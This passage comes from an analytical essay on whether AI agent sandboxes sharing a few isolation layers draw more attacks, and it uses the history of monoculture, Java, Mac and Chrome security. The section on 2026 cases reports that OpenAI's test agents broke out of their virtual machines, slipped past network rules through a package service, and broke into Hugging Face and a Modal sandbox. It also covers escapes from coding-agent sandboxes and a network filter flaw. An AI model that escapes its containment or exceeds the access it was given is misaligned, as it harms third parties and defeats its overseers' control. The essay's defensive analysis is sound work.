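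A state that wants one company's secrets finds out which isolation layer the company uses and buys an exploit for it. With the invented prices and a 50% chance of success, the purchase makes sense whenever the secrets are worth more than $800,000 to the state, regardless of the layer's market share. If the company moves from a layer with 60% of the market to one with 20%, the state needs a different exploit, and the company is safer only if that exploit is harder to get.

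Market share can therefore deter only attackers who rely on hitting many targets. This complicates Rosenzweig's advice that agencies with national security missions should buy from more than one supplier. He considers monocultures manageable for most organisations but a national security risk in government, and he discloses that his consulting firm has had clients with interests in the matter. Using two suppliers would limit how much of an agency a single exploit could open, but a foreign state could still buy two exploits, and states are the attackers such an agency has most reason to fear.

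Concentration may still affect states indirectly, through the companies that supply them. Spyware firms sell to many governments, so even if each client uses an exploit against only a few people, the firms have more reason to invest in a layer that many of those clients' future targets will use. A state that stockpiles its own exploits has a similar reason to start with the popular layers, since it can't know years ahead whom it will want to spy on. A company on a rare layer might then benefit after all, if the state has no exploit ready and has to pay to develop one.

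## The view that a few shared layers are easier to defend

A company that uses a rare isolation layer may escape some attackers, but it depends on fewer people to find the layer's flaws. The case for sharing is that a popular layer can attract the most attacks and still be the safest choice, because its defenders can do much more to protect it.

### The cost of diversity

In 2010 Schneier, who had co-written *CyberInsecurity*, argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* that the earlier paper's analysis made computers seem more alike than they are. Two machines with the same operating system may have different settings, networks, updates and antivirus software. These differences partly explain why the Storm worm infected only one to ten million of its more than a billion possible victims. The argument is less reassuring for sandboxes, because a cloud provider has good reasons to make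 its hosts as alike as possible.

Schneier also thought the analysis understated the drawbacks of diversity. A company that runs two systems needs people who understand both, and Schneier considered one system locked down by experts far more secure than two run by less expert people. The second system also adds little protection, because two systems are barely more diverse than one and an attacker can enter the network through either. Schneier advised companies to put all their eggs in one basket and "guard that basket", advice borrowed from Mark Twain.

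There may be too few different products to choose from. Bradner (2004) called the warnings about monoculture accurate but irrelevant, because it was next to impossible to name more than three operating systems for personal computers. Buyers of sandboxes have a few more options than that.

Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft argued in 2003, in a reply printed alongside Geer's *Monoculture*, that companies standardise because it makes computers cheaper to buy, run and maintain, and because any custom program has to be rewritten for each extra system. Airlines also standardise their aircraft, he said, rather than buy many types in case a design defect grounds one of them. He thought that variety belonged in the defences around a system, such as firewalls and antivirus software. Applied to agents, this would mean sharing an isolation layer but varying the monitoring and network rules around it.

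The analyst Michael Gartenberg warned that a business with several operating systems has to deal with the flaws in all of them (InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*). Gartenberg also pointed out that 16 of the previous year's 29 security advisories from CERT, an organisation that tracks serious flaws, involved Linux or other open-source products. Geer didn't dispute that Linux had flaws, and said that an all-Linux monoculture "would be just as bad". Cloud sandboxes are now fairly close to an all-Linux monoculture.

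### Which attacks a monoculture helps to stop

In 2007 the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and a workshop of experts met to consider the risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (a different person from Bruce Schneier) wrote up the findings. The report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguishes three kinds of attack:

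- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a system. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one careful configuration for everyone.
- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, for the reasons Geer gave.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to get into others that trust it. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can start with whichever machine is easiest to break into.

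A container's strength depends so much on its settings that a provider that configures every customer's agent sandbox can prevent many mistakes those customers would have made on their own. The experts believed that configuration errors were the main weakness at the time, but they had no data to confirm it.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) expected attackers to switch to technology attacks once the easy mistakes were gone. As a remedy, they proposed automated diversity, which keeps one product but randomly changes details of each copy, such as where it stores things in memory. An exploit that relies on those details will then usually crash the program instead of taking it over. Birman and Schneider concluded that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence.

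This protection works only some of the time, so an attacker who can rent new sandboxes cheaply can keep trying unless the provider notices the crashes. The 2008 report also raised concerns about using virtual machines to put many servers on one computer. It called the takeover of a virtual machine monitor, the software that runs the virtual machines, a "high-payoff compromise" because it gives the attacker control of every server on that computer.

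### Defence as a fixed cost

A market can be diverse even if each company runs only one system. If E2B stays on Firecracker and Modal stays on gVisor, neither needs experts in both. But each layer then needs its own defenders, and much of their work takes the same effort however many people use the layer. That work includes reviewing code by hand, fuzzing it (running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones break it), rewriting it in a language that prevents memory errors, and proving it correct.

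In the invented example of 1,000 targets, an attack on a layer worked half the time and became profitable at 400 users. If each successful attack costs the victim $4,000, twice what the attacker makes, each user of a layer under attack can expect to lose $2,000. If a thorough review that would stop the attacks costs $1 million, it is worth paying for when the layer has more than 500 users.

Concentration therefore helps defenders in this example only if it goes far enough. A layer with 60% of the market is worth defending, because the review saves its users $200,000 more than it costs. A layer with 20% isn't worth attacking. The worst position is in between, such as at 45%, where attackers make a profit but the review would cost $100,000 more than it saves.

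Someone also has to pay to defend a shared layer. No single user would spend $1 million to avoid losing $2,000, and each would prefer to let the others do it. AWS can justify the expense because it runs so much of its own business on Firecracker, and its competitors then benefit for free. A popular layer without such an owner could end up with few defenders.

The provider of a shared platform can also fix everyone's sandbox at once. With Slammer, each computer's owner had to install the patch. AWS can even replace the entire isolation layer underneath its customers. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how AWS did this for Lambda, moving customers onto Firecracker "seamlessly".

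This works only for customers of a managed service. Companies that run Firecracker on their own machines have to update it themselves and may be running an old version, like the one in E2B's self-hosted software. A public patch can make things worse for them at first, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

### What Firecracker leaves out

A shared layer is also easier to defend if it is small. QEMU, a virtual machine monitor often used with KVM, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, according to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work*.

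Firecracker's developers started with a copy of crosvm, a smaller monitor from Google, and removed over half of its code. They report in the slides for their talk, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, that Firecracker has 96% fewer lines than QEMU. If QEMU has 1.4 million lines, Firecracker has roughly 56,000.

Most of the reduction comes from hardware that Firecracker doesn't emulate. Apart from the network, storage and keyboard devices, Fly.io's *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* lists only a channel to the host, a source of random numbers and a text console. Firecracker has no USB, BIOS (the software that starts an ordinary PC) or PCI bus (which normally connects a PC to its devices). The virtual machine boots straight into its own kernel.

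Each imitated device needs code to interpret whatever the sandbox sends it, and hostile code can send anything. Leaving out a device, such as a USB controller, removes any mistakes in its code that an attacker could exploit. A smaller program also needs less from the host. *Firecracker* (2020), a blog summary of the design paper, notes that KVM and QEMU together need up to 270 different system calls. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), who compared Firecracker with gVisor, write that both designs follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the powers it needs, so that an attacker who takes over one part gains less.

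Firecracker doesn't necessarily have 96% fewer flaws than QEMU. The devices it kept are the ones every sandbox uses, and some of the code it dropped may have been out of attackers' reach anyway. Firecracker's small size also doesn't shrink KVM.

A layer's record of published flaws is hard to interpret too. A short list could mean that the code is sound or that few people have looked. The best evidence would be repeated searches by skilled outsiders who published what they found and how hard they looked.

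### What cheaper proof changes

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking every step, that a program always does what its specification requires. Testing shows only that the program handled the inputs somebody tried. If a specification stated that code in a sandbox can never write to the host's memory, a proof would rule out every escape that depends on such a write, including ones nobody has thought of.

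For a long time, formal verification was too much work for almost everyone. The usual example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel of about 8,500 lines of code that reportedly took 20 person-years to verify. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) corrects this to 11 person-years, because the 20 included building libraries that other projects could reuse.

The same article cites research which found that proof length grows with the square of specification length. A layer with a specification twice as long would then need about four times as much proof. This is another reason to keep a shared layer small.

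With AI, proving properties of software takes much less work. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), which Anthropic published with the company Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

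A few weeks for 123 libraries isn't directly comparable to 11 years for one kernel, because the proofs cover different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says it should. Claude's proofs show that 239 test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed check on any input under 64 megabytes. They also assume a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, whereas KVM must handle many processor cores working at once, and cloud servers mostly use x86 or Arm processors.

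Other projects have since removed some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program on an x86 processor. On Arm processors, AI agents at Google DeepMind proved key security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal without changing its code (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*).

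Parno (2026) explains in *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* that Amazon has already used proof to verify key components of its Nitro Isolation Engine, which helps keep customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon can spread the cost of this work over more customers than most companies have.

That advantage shrinks, though, if proof becomes cheap enough. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make it affordable to verify much more software. In the invented example, a proof that cost $100,000 and stopped the same attacks as the $1 million review would be worth paying for with 50 users instead of 500. Any layer popular enough to attack would then also be worth proving correct, so the dangerous middle ground would disappear. Companies could choose a rarer layer without giving up the best defences.

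Some parts of verification still take a lot of work even as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck is now deciding what to prove and how to model the system. A computer can check the roughly 6.5 million lines of the Signal proofs, but those proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that have to be right. Each isolation layer would need similar work, so sharing one would still have some advantage.

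A mistake or omission in that work can leave a proved program open to attack. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran such a program 105 million times. It found no memory errors in the program's own code, but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered. For a sandbox, side channels are an obvious gap, because a proof about what a program computes doesn't necessarily cover the traces the program leaves in the processor.

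*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs of under 200,000 lines as one of the less risky investments. Firecracker fits that description, but it runs on KVM, which is harder to verify because it is part of the Linux kernel and relies on much of the rest of it. Even a perfect proof of Firecracker would leave a large part of the isolation boundary unproved.

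### Old flaws in popular code

Widely used code doesn't always get the attention that this argument assumes. The 123 libraries that Claude worked on all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes important open-source software. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), on the Russian news site OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. Some had gone unnoticed for years. One was a buffer overflow, a type of memory error, in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files.

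In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) looked for this pattern in 700 releases of 38 popular programs from 1999 to 2007. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first public flaw was longer than the time from the first flaw to the second. They called this initial quiet period a honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days. If the easiest flaws came to light first, the reverse would be expected, with a release most at risk when it was new and discoveries slowing down afterward.

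In 77% of cases, the first flaw also affected earlier versions, so people had already missed it at least once. The paper also cites a study of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. Code from the oldest version studied accounted for 62% of the flaws found over seven and a half years, and it took more than two and a half years for the first half of those to be reported.

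Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers' familiarity with the code is the most important factor early on. Releases that reused more old code had shorter honeymoons (the time between release and the discovery of the first vulnerability), presumably because attackers had less to learn.

This finding mostly supports using a variety of layers. If attackers need time to learn an unfamiliar layer, its users get some protection even if the code is no better than Firecracker's. But 110 days is short for a company that expects to use the same layer for years. The study also counted only flaws that became public, so a state could have found one during the honeymoon and kept it secret. And its data come from a time when people had to learn the code themselves, which AI models can now do much faster.

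A honeymoon also depends on code being new to attackers, and even a popular layer can contain new code. Clark and colleagues suggested that automated diversity might give even old software a second honeymoon. That would fit Birman and Schneider's proposal, in which everyone uses the same product but each copy is slightly different.

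## The view that attackers will avoid the isolation layer

The number of people attacking or defending a popular isolation layer matters less if attackers rarely need to break it. A useful sandbox has to let some things in and out, such as software packages, files and requests to other services, and abusing these openings may be easier than breaking Firecracker or gVisor. On this view, attackers choose the easiest way to get what they want, which is seldom to break the isolation layer.

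### Why most weaknesses go unused

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why few ordinary internet users have their accounts hijacked even though many have poor password habits. In one survey they cited, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%.

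Their explanation is that most internet attackers are volume attackers, who use the same method on millions of people without knowing in advance where it will work. The expected gain from a method is

Gain = (1 − F) × (sum over all users of p × G) − C

Here F is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, p is the chance that a given user falls for the method, G is what the attacker would get from that user, and C is the cost of trying the method on the whole crowd.

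Suppose 1% of people use their dog's name as their banking password. If a script can find the dog's name for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%, it will get into about one account per million people tried. Other attackers who try the same method will get into the same account and have to share the money. People with bad passwords are safe from this method because too few of them made the same bad choice for it to be profitable.

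Even a profitable method may go unused if there is a better one. Researchers had found an elegant way to defeat the PIN check on European payment cards, but Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for criminals to use it, because American cards also worked in Europe, were just as valuable and didn't have the protection. Attackers could likewise have little reason to escape from a microVM if stolen passwords lead to the same data.

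The survey figures support the puzzle better than the explanation, since nobody checked the formula against attackers' real profits. The model also leaves out targeted attackers and concentrates on consumers, who have no security staff. Florêncio and Herley concluded that how common a practice is matters at least as much as how weak it is, and they cited *CyberInsecurity* on the value of diversity. The model is therefore only partly reassuring about isolation layers, because a great many sandboxes use Firecracker, whereas few people use their dog's name as a password.

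### Attackers who reuse old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, asked when an attacker who already has a working exploit will pay for another. A new exploit costs a lot to develop, while an old one costs little to keep using. A mass attacker should therefore stay with the old one until patches have removed too many of its targets. In the model, the best time to wait is

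T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)]

C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, and M is the number of extra machines the exploit would open. λ is the rate at which owners patch their machines, and δ is how heavily the attacker discounts future income. Attackers should wait longer to develop an exploit if it is expensive, and less time if it opens many new machines. A second exploit for the same version of a program opens hardly any new machines, so attackers should rarely develop one.

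To test this, Allodi and colleagues used attack records that the security company Symantec had gathered from more than a million computers, with up to three years of history for each. They compared pairs of attacks on similar machines. Among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. An earlier paper on the same records, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that an exploit lasted about two years before a new one replaced it.

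Attackers also mostly exploited only one flaw per software version. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer. The exploit for the second was nearly a copy of the exploit for the first, so it took almost no extra work to write. The model predicts that attackers stop waiting in that case.

The model explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and it had to use a rating of each flaw's complexity in place of the real cost of an exploit. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. The results are also hard to apply to hypervisors because Symantec could record only attacks that its products detected, so it would have missed new exploits that nobody had noticed. The data are from 2013 or earlier and provide little evidence about state attackers.

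However, the study suggests that a mass attacker would first try sandboxes on old versions of Firecracker, where an existing exploit may still work.

### Policy and isolation

Some writers on agent security reach a similar view from the defender's side. They stress policy, the rules about which files, credentials and network addresses an agent may reach. If the policy lets a hijacked agent read a password and send it to any website, a stronger virtual machine won't prevent the theft.

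Red Hat Developer (2026) published a test of the two kinds of protection, separately and together, on three copies of the same coding agent. The first ran in a Kata microVM with no filtering of its network traffic. The second ran in an ordinary container under OpenShell, an NVIDIA tool that restricts an agent's access to files and the network. The third had both protections.

| Protection | Sending secrets to an outside server | Exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel |
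|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Succeeded | Failed |
| OpenShell only | Failed | Succeeded |
| Both | Failed | Failed |

The microVM let the secrets out because sending data is normal program behavior. OpenShell blocked the transfer because the server wasn't on its list of approved addresses. But OpenShell relies on the kernel to enforce its rules, so it couldn't contain an attack on the kernel.

Red Hat sells the microVM product and chose one attack to suit each tool, so the outcome was largely predictable. The tester also ran the attacks directly instead of waiting for a model to follow a malicious instruction. That is a reasonable way to test a sandbox, but it doesn't measure how often real attackers would use either route.

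The choice of kernel flaw is more informative. The flaw was present in Linux for about nine years, and in May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The exploit is simple and works reliably on unpatched machines. Attackers clearly do use kernel flaws that are this easy to exploit, although the listing doesn't show that anyone used this one to escape from an agent's sandbox.

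### Three cases from 2026

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), a series from the company Pillar Security, described ways out of the sandboxes of four coding agents. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later use. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported that the startup AIR had found a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter that could let an agent send data to places it wasn't supposed to reach. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had reached the internet through a flaw in a service that supplied software packages, and had then broken into Hugging Face.

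All three fit the view that attackers will go around the isolation layer, some better than others. The coding agents Pillar studied run on developers' own computers, where many other programs read the files an agent writes. A cloud microVM has fewer such programs around it, although someone will eventually use the agent's work there too. Google judged the two findings about its Antigravity product difficult to exploit, and Pillar sells protection against this kind of problem.

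In Vercel's case the flaw was in the filter, so the strength of the Firecracker microVM made no difference. AIR found no sign that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule that out. By mid-October Vercel had told AIR that it needed more time to work out a fix.

The Hugging Face case is more complicated because the agents did break through part of their isolation. According to OpenAI's technical report, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. When one then tried to reach the internet, OpenAI's network rules, which are a matter of policy rather than isolation, blocked it until it found a way out through the package service.

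At Hugging Face, the agents combined newly discovered flaws with credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. They also took control of a customer's application in a sandbox at Modal and used it as a base for further attacks. They could do this without escaping the sandbox.

OpenAI had asked these agents to solve difficult hacking exercises, and they used a great deal of computing power looking for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the exercises they discussed with one another during the incident came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A criminal would probably have moved on to something easier. Even though these agents kept trying when a task looked impossible, their main way out was the package service.

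Attackers who go around the isolation layer may still go through shared software. Every Vercel customer who relies on the network filter is exposed to its flaws. Other companies also use the package service, a commercial product whose maker has since fixed the flaw, according to Fortune (2026). The arguments about concentration may therefore apply as much to filters and package services as to hypervisors, and fewer people are probably searching filters and package services for ways out of a sandbox.

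### What happens as configurations improve

One objection to this view is that these routes are easy only while operators leave them open. As operators tighten their policies, attackers will have more reason to try to escape the isolation layer. Birman and Schneider expected a similar shift once a monoculture had removed the easy configuration mistakes.

The invented example of 1,000 targets can show when attackers would avoid the isolation layer. Attacking the layer with 60% of the market gained $200,000 after the $400,000 cost of the exploit. In an extended version of the example, attackers also have an easier route, such as a common mistake in network rules, that costs $50,000 to exploit and is equally common among users of every layer.

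| Targets open to the easy route | Gain from the easy route | Extra gain from also attacking the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $750,000 | −$40,000 |
| 20% | $350,000 | $80,000 |
| 10% | $150,000 | $140,000 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $170,000 |

The last column counts only victims that the easy route missed. When more than a third of targets are open to the easy route, too few remain to cover the price of an escape, so attackers leave the isolation layer alone. When fewer than a third are open, an attacker with enough money will use both routes. An attacker who can afford only one will switch to attacking the layer when the easy route works on fewer than one target in eight. Poor configurations therefore protect the layer completely only when they are very common, and operators could make an escape worth buying long before they had fixed most of their mistakes.

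A cheaper escape would have the same effect. If it cost $100,000 instead of $400,000, it would be worth adding as long as the easy route worked on fewer than five targets in six. Herley says cost is the main limit on attackers, and if exploits cost nothing, attackers could afford to use every weakness they found. The work-averse model also depends on exploits being costly.

The example assumes that both routes lead to the same thing, but an escape might expose other customers' data on the same host, which hijacking an agent usually doesn't. Tighter policy widens this difference because it reduces what a hijacked agent can reach without changing what is on the rest of the host.

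Targeted attackers may also attack the isolation layer sooner. In Florêncio and Herley's model, an attacker with a single target chooses the method with the best chance of success for its cost. Against a careless company, that is probably a stolen password. If a company has strict network rules and gives its agents few credentials, the isolation layer may be the best remaining option, even if most other companies are still easy to attack in other ways.

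Better configurations won't necessarily push attackers to the isolation layer quickly, though. In early July, OpenAI blocked the known weaknesses in its package service and removed a shared credential. Within about three days, agents had found another flaw in the same service and regained internet access. Supporting software can have many flaws, and fixing one may send attackers to the next. OpenAI has since said it is both restricting internet access and building more isolated sandboxes, so it evidently doesn't think better policy is enough.

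No public data seem to show attackers' effort moving from configurations to isolation layers. Showing such a shift would take several years of records of how attackers escaped or bypassed agents' sandboxes, and some measure of how well operators had configured them. The Symantec study comes closest, since it found that new exploits arrived as software was updated, but it followed attacks on ordinary computers and didn't look at configurations.

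Most public cases come from researchers and AI laboratories. Security companies have reasons to publish flaws in well-known products, especially flaws that their own tools would catch, and they can test a coding agent on a laptop much more easily than attack a cloud provider's hosts. Criminals don't publish their methods, and a state that had an escape from Firecracker would try hard to hide it. We can infer from the public cases that ways around the layer are common and that capable attackers can find them, but we can't infer how rare escapes are, because the people most likely to pay for an escape are also the least likely to report it.

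## Whether attackers follow market share: browsers, plug-ins and hypervisors

Agent sandboxes haven't been common for long enough to show whether attackers prefer popular isolation layers. The longer history of personal computers, browsers and company servers partly supports the idea that concentration attracts attacks, but attackers have also moved away from very common products after those products became harder to break.

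### When Macs became worth attacking

For years criminals wrote very little malware for Apple's Macs. O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to predict when that would change. In the model, a criminal can attack either Macs or all other computers, most of which run Windows, and picks whichever would produce more infections. The model assumes that antivirus software runs on every computer except Macs and stops 80% of new malware. It also assumes that every computer is worth the same and that switching targets costs nothing.

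If f is the share of computers that aren't Macs and v is the value of infecting one computer, the two choices are equally good when

(1 − 0.8) × f × v = (1 − f) × v

The value cancels out, which leaves f = 5/6. Criminals should therefore turn to Macs once Macs make up one-sixth of all computers, or about 17%. The same equation gives very different thresholds if antivirus software works better or worse than that:

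| Malware that antivirus software stops | Mac market share at which Macs become the better target |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

In April 2012 a malicious program called Flashback infected about 700,000 Macs. Rik Farrow, in ;login:'s *Musings* (2012), put the Mac's market share at about 11%, so the attack came earlier than the model predicted. In an article by Andy Greenberg that appears on MacSurfer, O'Donnell attributed this to improvements in antivirus software. Even the worst product in a recent test had detected 93.1% of malware. Greenberg calculated that this lowered the threshold to a 6.5% market share, which Macs had passed years before.

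With that correction, 93% detection and an 11% market share would mean that an attack on Macs infected nearly twice as many computers as an attack on everything else. Most criminals should then have switched to Macs, but they didn't. In 2015 the analyst Rich Mogull said that all the Mac malware ever seen came to significantly less than the Windows malware seen in an hour (quoted in MacDailyNews, 2015). The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because criminals constantly produce new variants of Windows malware to get past antivirus software, but it is still hard to reconcile with a model in which Macs had become the better target.

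The most likely explanation is that switching to Macs took extra work, a factor O'Donnell admitted leaving out. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* describes an established black market in Windows malware and no real market for Mac tools. Breaking into either kind of computer took about the same effort, but a criminal who wanted to attack Macs first had to learn a new system and build the tools.

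It's also hard to say what the Mac's market share was. Engadget (2011) reported counts of visitors to popular websites in February 2011 that put it between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. Arce cites 7.5% for personal computers in 2016. The first kit for building Mac malware went on sale in 2011, which Computerwoche thought seemed to fit O'Donnell's prediction. The prediction was early, late or about right, depending on the country and the event one picks.

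Apple's slow patching also helped Flashback. The malware exploited a flaw in Apple's version of Java, software that lets the same program run on many kinds of computer. Apple fixed the flaw 48 days after Oracle, which makes Java, released its own patch. The attackers could study that patch instead of finding a new flaw, so the attack took less work regardless of market share.

Better defences on a popular product can make a rare one more attractive to attackers, and this is the part of the model that applies best to sandboxes. Suppose one isolation layer has 60% of the market, another has 20%, and exploits for both cost the same. Attackers do better against the smaller layer once an attack on it is more than three times as likely to work as one on the larger layer. If AWS and others made Firecracker much harder to escape, users of less popular layers could face more attackers than before.

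### Java in almost every browser

A plug-in is an extra program that lets a browser show content it can't handle itself. Java and Flash were the best-known plug-ins, and criminals could use flaws in either to infect a computer when its user only visited a web page. Cisco (2014) cites figures from Java's website that 97% of companies' desktop computers ran Java, as did 89% of all desktop computers in the United States.

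Criminals usually attacked plug-ins with exploit packs, which Kaspersky's *Java under attack* compares to sets of keys. When someone opened a malicious page, the pack checked their browser and Java version, then chose an exploit to match. An attacker with such a pack doesn't have to choose one product to attack, as O'Donnell's criminals do. Splitting a market among several products protects users less if attackers can easily include an exploit for each one.

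In 2013, Java accounted for 91% of the compromises that one Cisco product recorded. Kaspersky (2013) found that 90.5% of the exploit attempts it detected that year targeted Java, while IBM put the share at 50% for December. The companies had different customers and counted different things. When Cisco counted every kind of malware that its customers encountered on the web, Java's monthly share was only 5% to 14%.

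Kaspersky thought that criminals attacked Java because so many people used it, not because it was the most vulnerable software available. Oracle said that more than three billion devices used Java. In Kaspersky's account, Java had many known flaws partly because many people were looking for them.

But Java was also easy to attack. About six weeks after its newest version came out, only 42.5% of the Java users in Kaspersky's data had installed it. Cisco found that 76% of its business customers still had Java 6, which Oracle no longer supported, though often alongside a newer version. In eWeek's *Java Attacks Surge in 2013*, Brian Gorenc of the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws and reports them to vendors, said Java appealed to attackers mainly because most copies were out of date, so they could keep using their old exploits. Allodi and colleagues' model of work-averse attackers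 would also predict this.

Comparing Java with other common programs gives Gorenc's explanation a little more support. AV-TEST, which tests antivirus software, counted over 82,000 exploits for Java across its versions, nearly 37,000 for Adobe Reader and over 20,000 for Flash. Reader and Flash were also widely installed, so popularity alone probably doesn't explain the difference. However, these are counts of distinct exploits, and some exploits infect many more people than others.

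Java's decline is more informative. Cisco reported that only one of the ten flaws attackers exploited most in 2014 was in Java. Cisco's researchers credited Oracle's work on reducing flaws, newer versions that patched themselves, and browsers that blocked old versions. The timing of the decline is uncertain, because Cisco had also reported that Java's share of compromises rose to 93% in May 2014 (Help Net Security, *The weak links in an increasingly dynamic threat landscape*). Computerworld Australia reported that exploits for Silverlight, a Microsoft plug-in, increased as those for Java fell.

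Better patching drove attackers away from Java, which suggests they cared about more than how many computers had it. But blocking old copies of Java in the browser both made it harder to attack and shrank its effective market share, because a malicious page could reach fewer computers. Even this case therefore doesn't cleanly separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of market share.

Chrome stopped supporting the Java plug-in in 2015, and Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. Attackers who wanted to infect computers through web pages then had to attack the browser itself.

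### How Chrome made attackers use more flaws

Google released Chrome in 2008 as a browser split into two main parts. The rendering engine turns the code of a web page into a picture on the screen, and the browser kernel handles files, saved passwords and the network. The rendering engine has to interpret whatever a website sends, which makes it the most likely place for an attack to succeed, so Chrome runs it in a sandbox.

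In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis give the example of the small icon beside a site's name. The browser kernel downloads the icon but doesn't decode it. It hands the file to the sandboxed rendering engine, which returns a simple grid of pixels. An image that exploits a flaw in the decoder can therefore take over only the rendering engine.

To estimate how much this would help, Barth and colleagues worked out where a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari would have fallen in Chrome's design. The sandbox would have limited the damage from 38 of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and more sandboxing wouldn't have helped with eight of those.

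But Chrome ran plug-ins outside the sandbox by default, with all the user's privileges, because existing plug-ins and websites depended on this. An attacker with an exploit for Java or Flash could install malware without escaping from the sandbox. While that route was open, the quality of the sandbox made little difference to many attackers, as with the flaw in Vercel's network filter.

The early sandbox also didn't protect websites from one another. Pages from several sites shared one rendering process, so until 2015 an attacker could steal a person's secrets from other sites with a single flaw. Google's Site Isolation project changed this by putting different sites in separate processes (Google, 2022). An attacker now usually needs at least two flaws, one to take over the rendering process and another to reach the browser kernel or the operating system.

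### What happened to browser zero-days

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, recorded no zero-days against Chrome from 2015 to 2018. According to The Cyber Post, it counted 14 against all browsers in 2020, more than half of them in Chrome, and 25 in 2021, including 14 in Chrome.

During this period other browsers were adopting Chrome's code. Most now use Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and Microsoft's Edge switched to it in 2020. A flaw in the shared code can expose all of them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025) warned clients about a flaw exploited in Chrome that also affected Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. *What it means for Chrome to have ‘in-the-wild’ exploits*, a news article about Google's explanation of the increase, compares Chromium's position to Flash's former position.

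Google gave several reasons for the increase other than market share, so it is weaker evidence that attackers follow market share than it looks. Browser makers had become more willing to announce that attackers were using a flaw, and Google's own researchers had become better at catching attacks. Google doubts that Chrome went unattacked between 2015 and 2018. Browsers had also become more complex, which gave them more flaws. And attackers had begun to target browsers directly (9to5Google's *Google explains how modern Chrome attacks increasingly require multiple zero days* (2022)), as one would expect once Flash was gone.

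A better sandbox can raise the number of exploited flaws that researchers find. If attackers carry out ten campaigns a year with one flaw each, researchers can find at most ten flaws. If a better sandbox forces attackers to use two flaws per campaign, researchers can find up to twenty, even though attackers achieve no more than before and have to work harder.

The later figures fit the market-share explanation less well. Google counted 69 zero-days in all kinds of software in 2021 and 41 in 2022. Charrier and colleagues give totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 2025 total, or at most eight, compared with 25 in 2021. The counts come from different Google teams and may not match exactly, but the fall is large, and most browsers were still based on Chromium.

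Charrier and colleagues think the fall suggests browser defences are working. They also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Another possible reason, given by Stone (2023) in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, is that many attackers were moving to zero-click exploits, which work without the victim opening a link and usually target something other than the browser.

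Attackers who escaped from browser sandboxes in 2025 mostly did so through the software underneath. The escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed exploited the operating system or the software for particular hardware, such as the graphics chips in some phones, and none exploited a flaw generic to the browser sandbox. An exploit for one maker's graphics chip works on fewer devices than a flaw in Chrome's own sandbox would, so some attackers seem willing to reach fewer devices in return for an easier escape.

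For agents, this is a reason to pay as much attention to what lies beneath an isolation layer, including the software for any graphics processor that a host shares with its sandboxes, as to the layer itself.

### Telling the explanations apart

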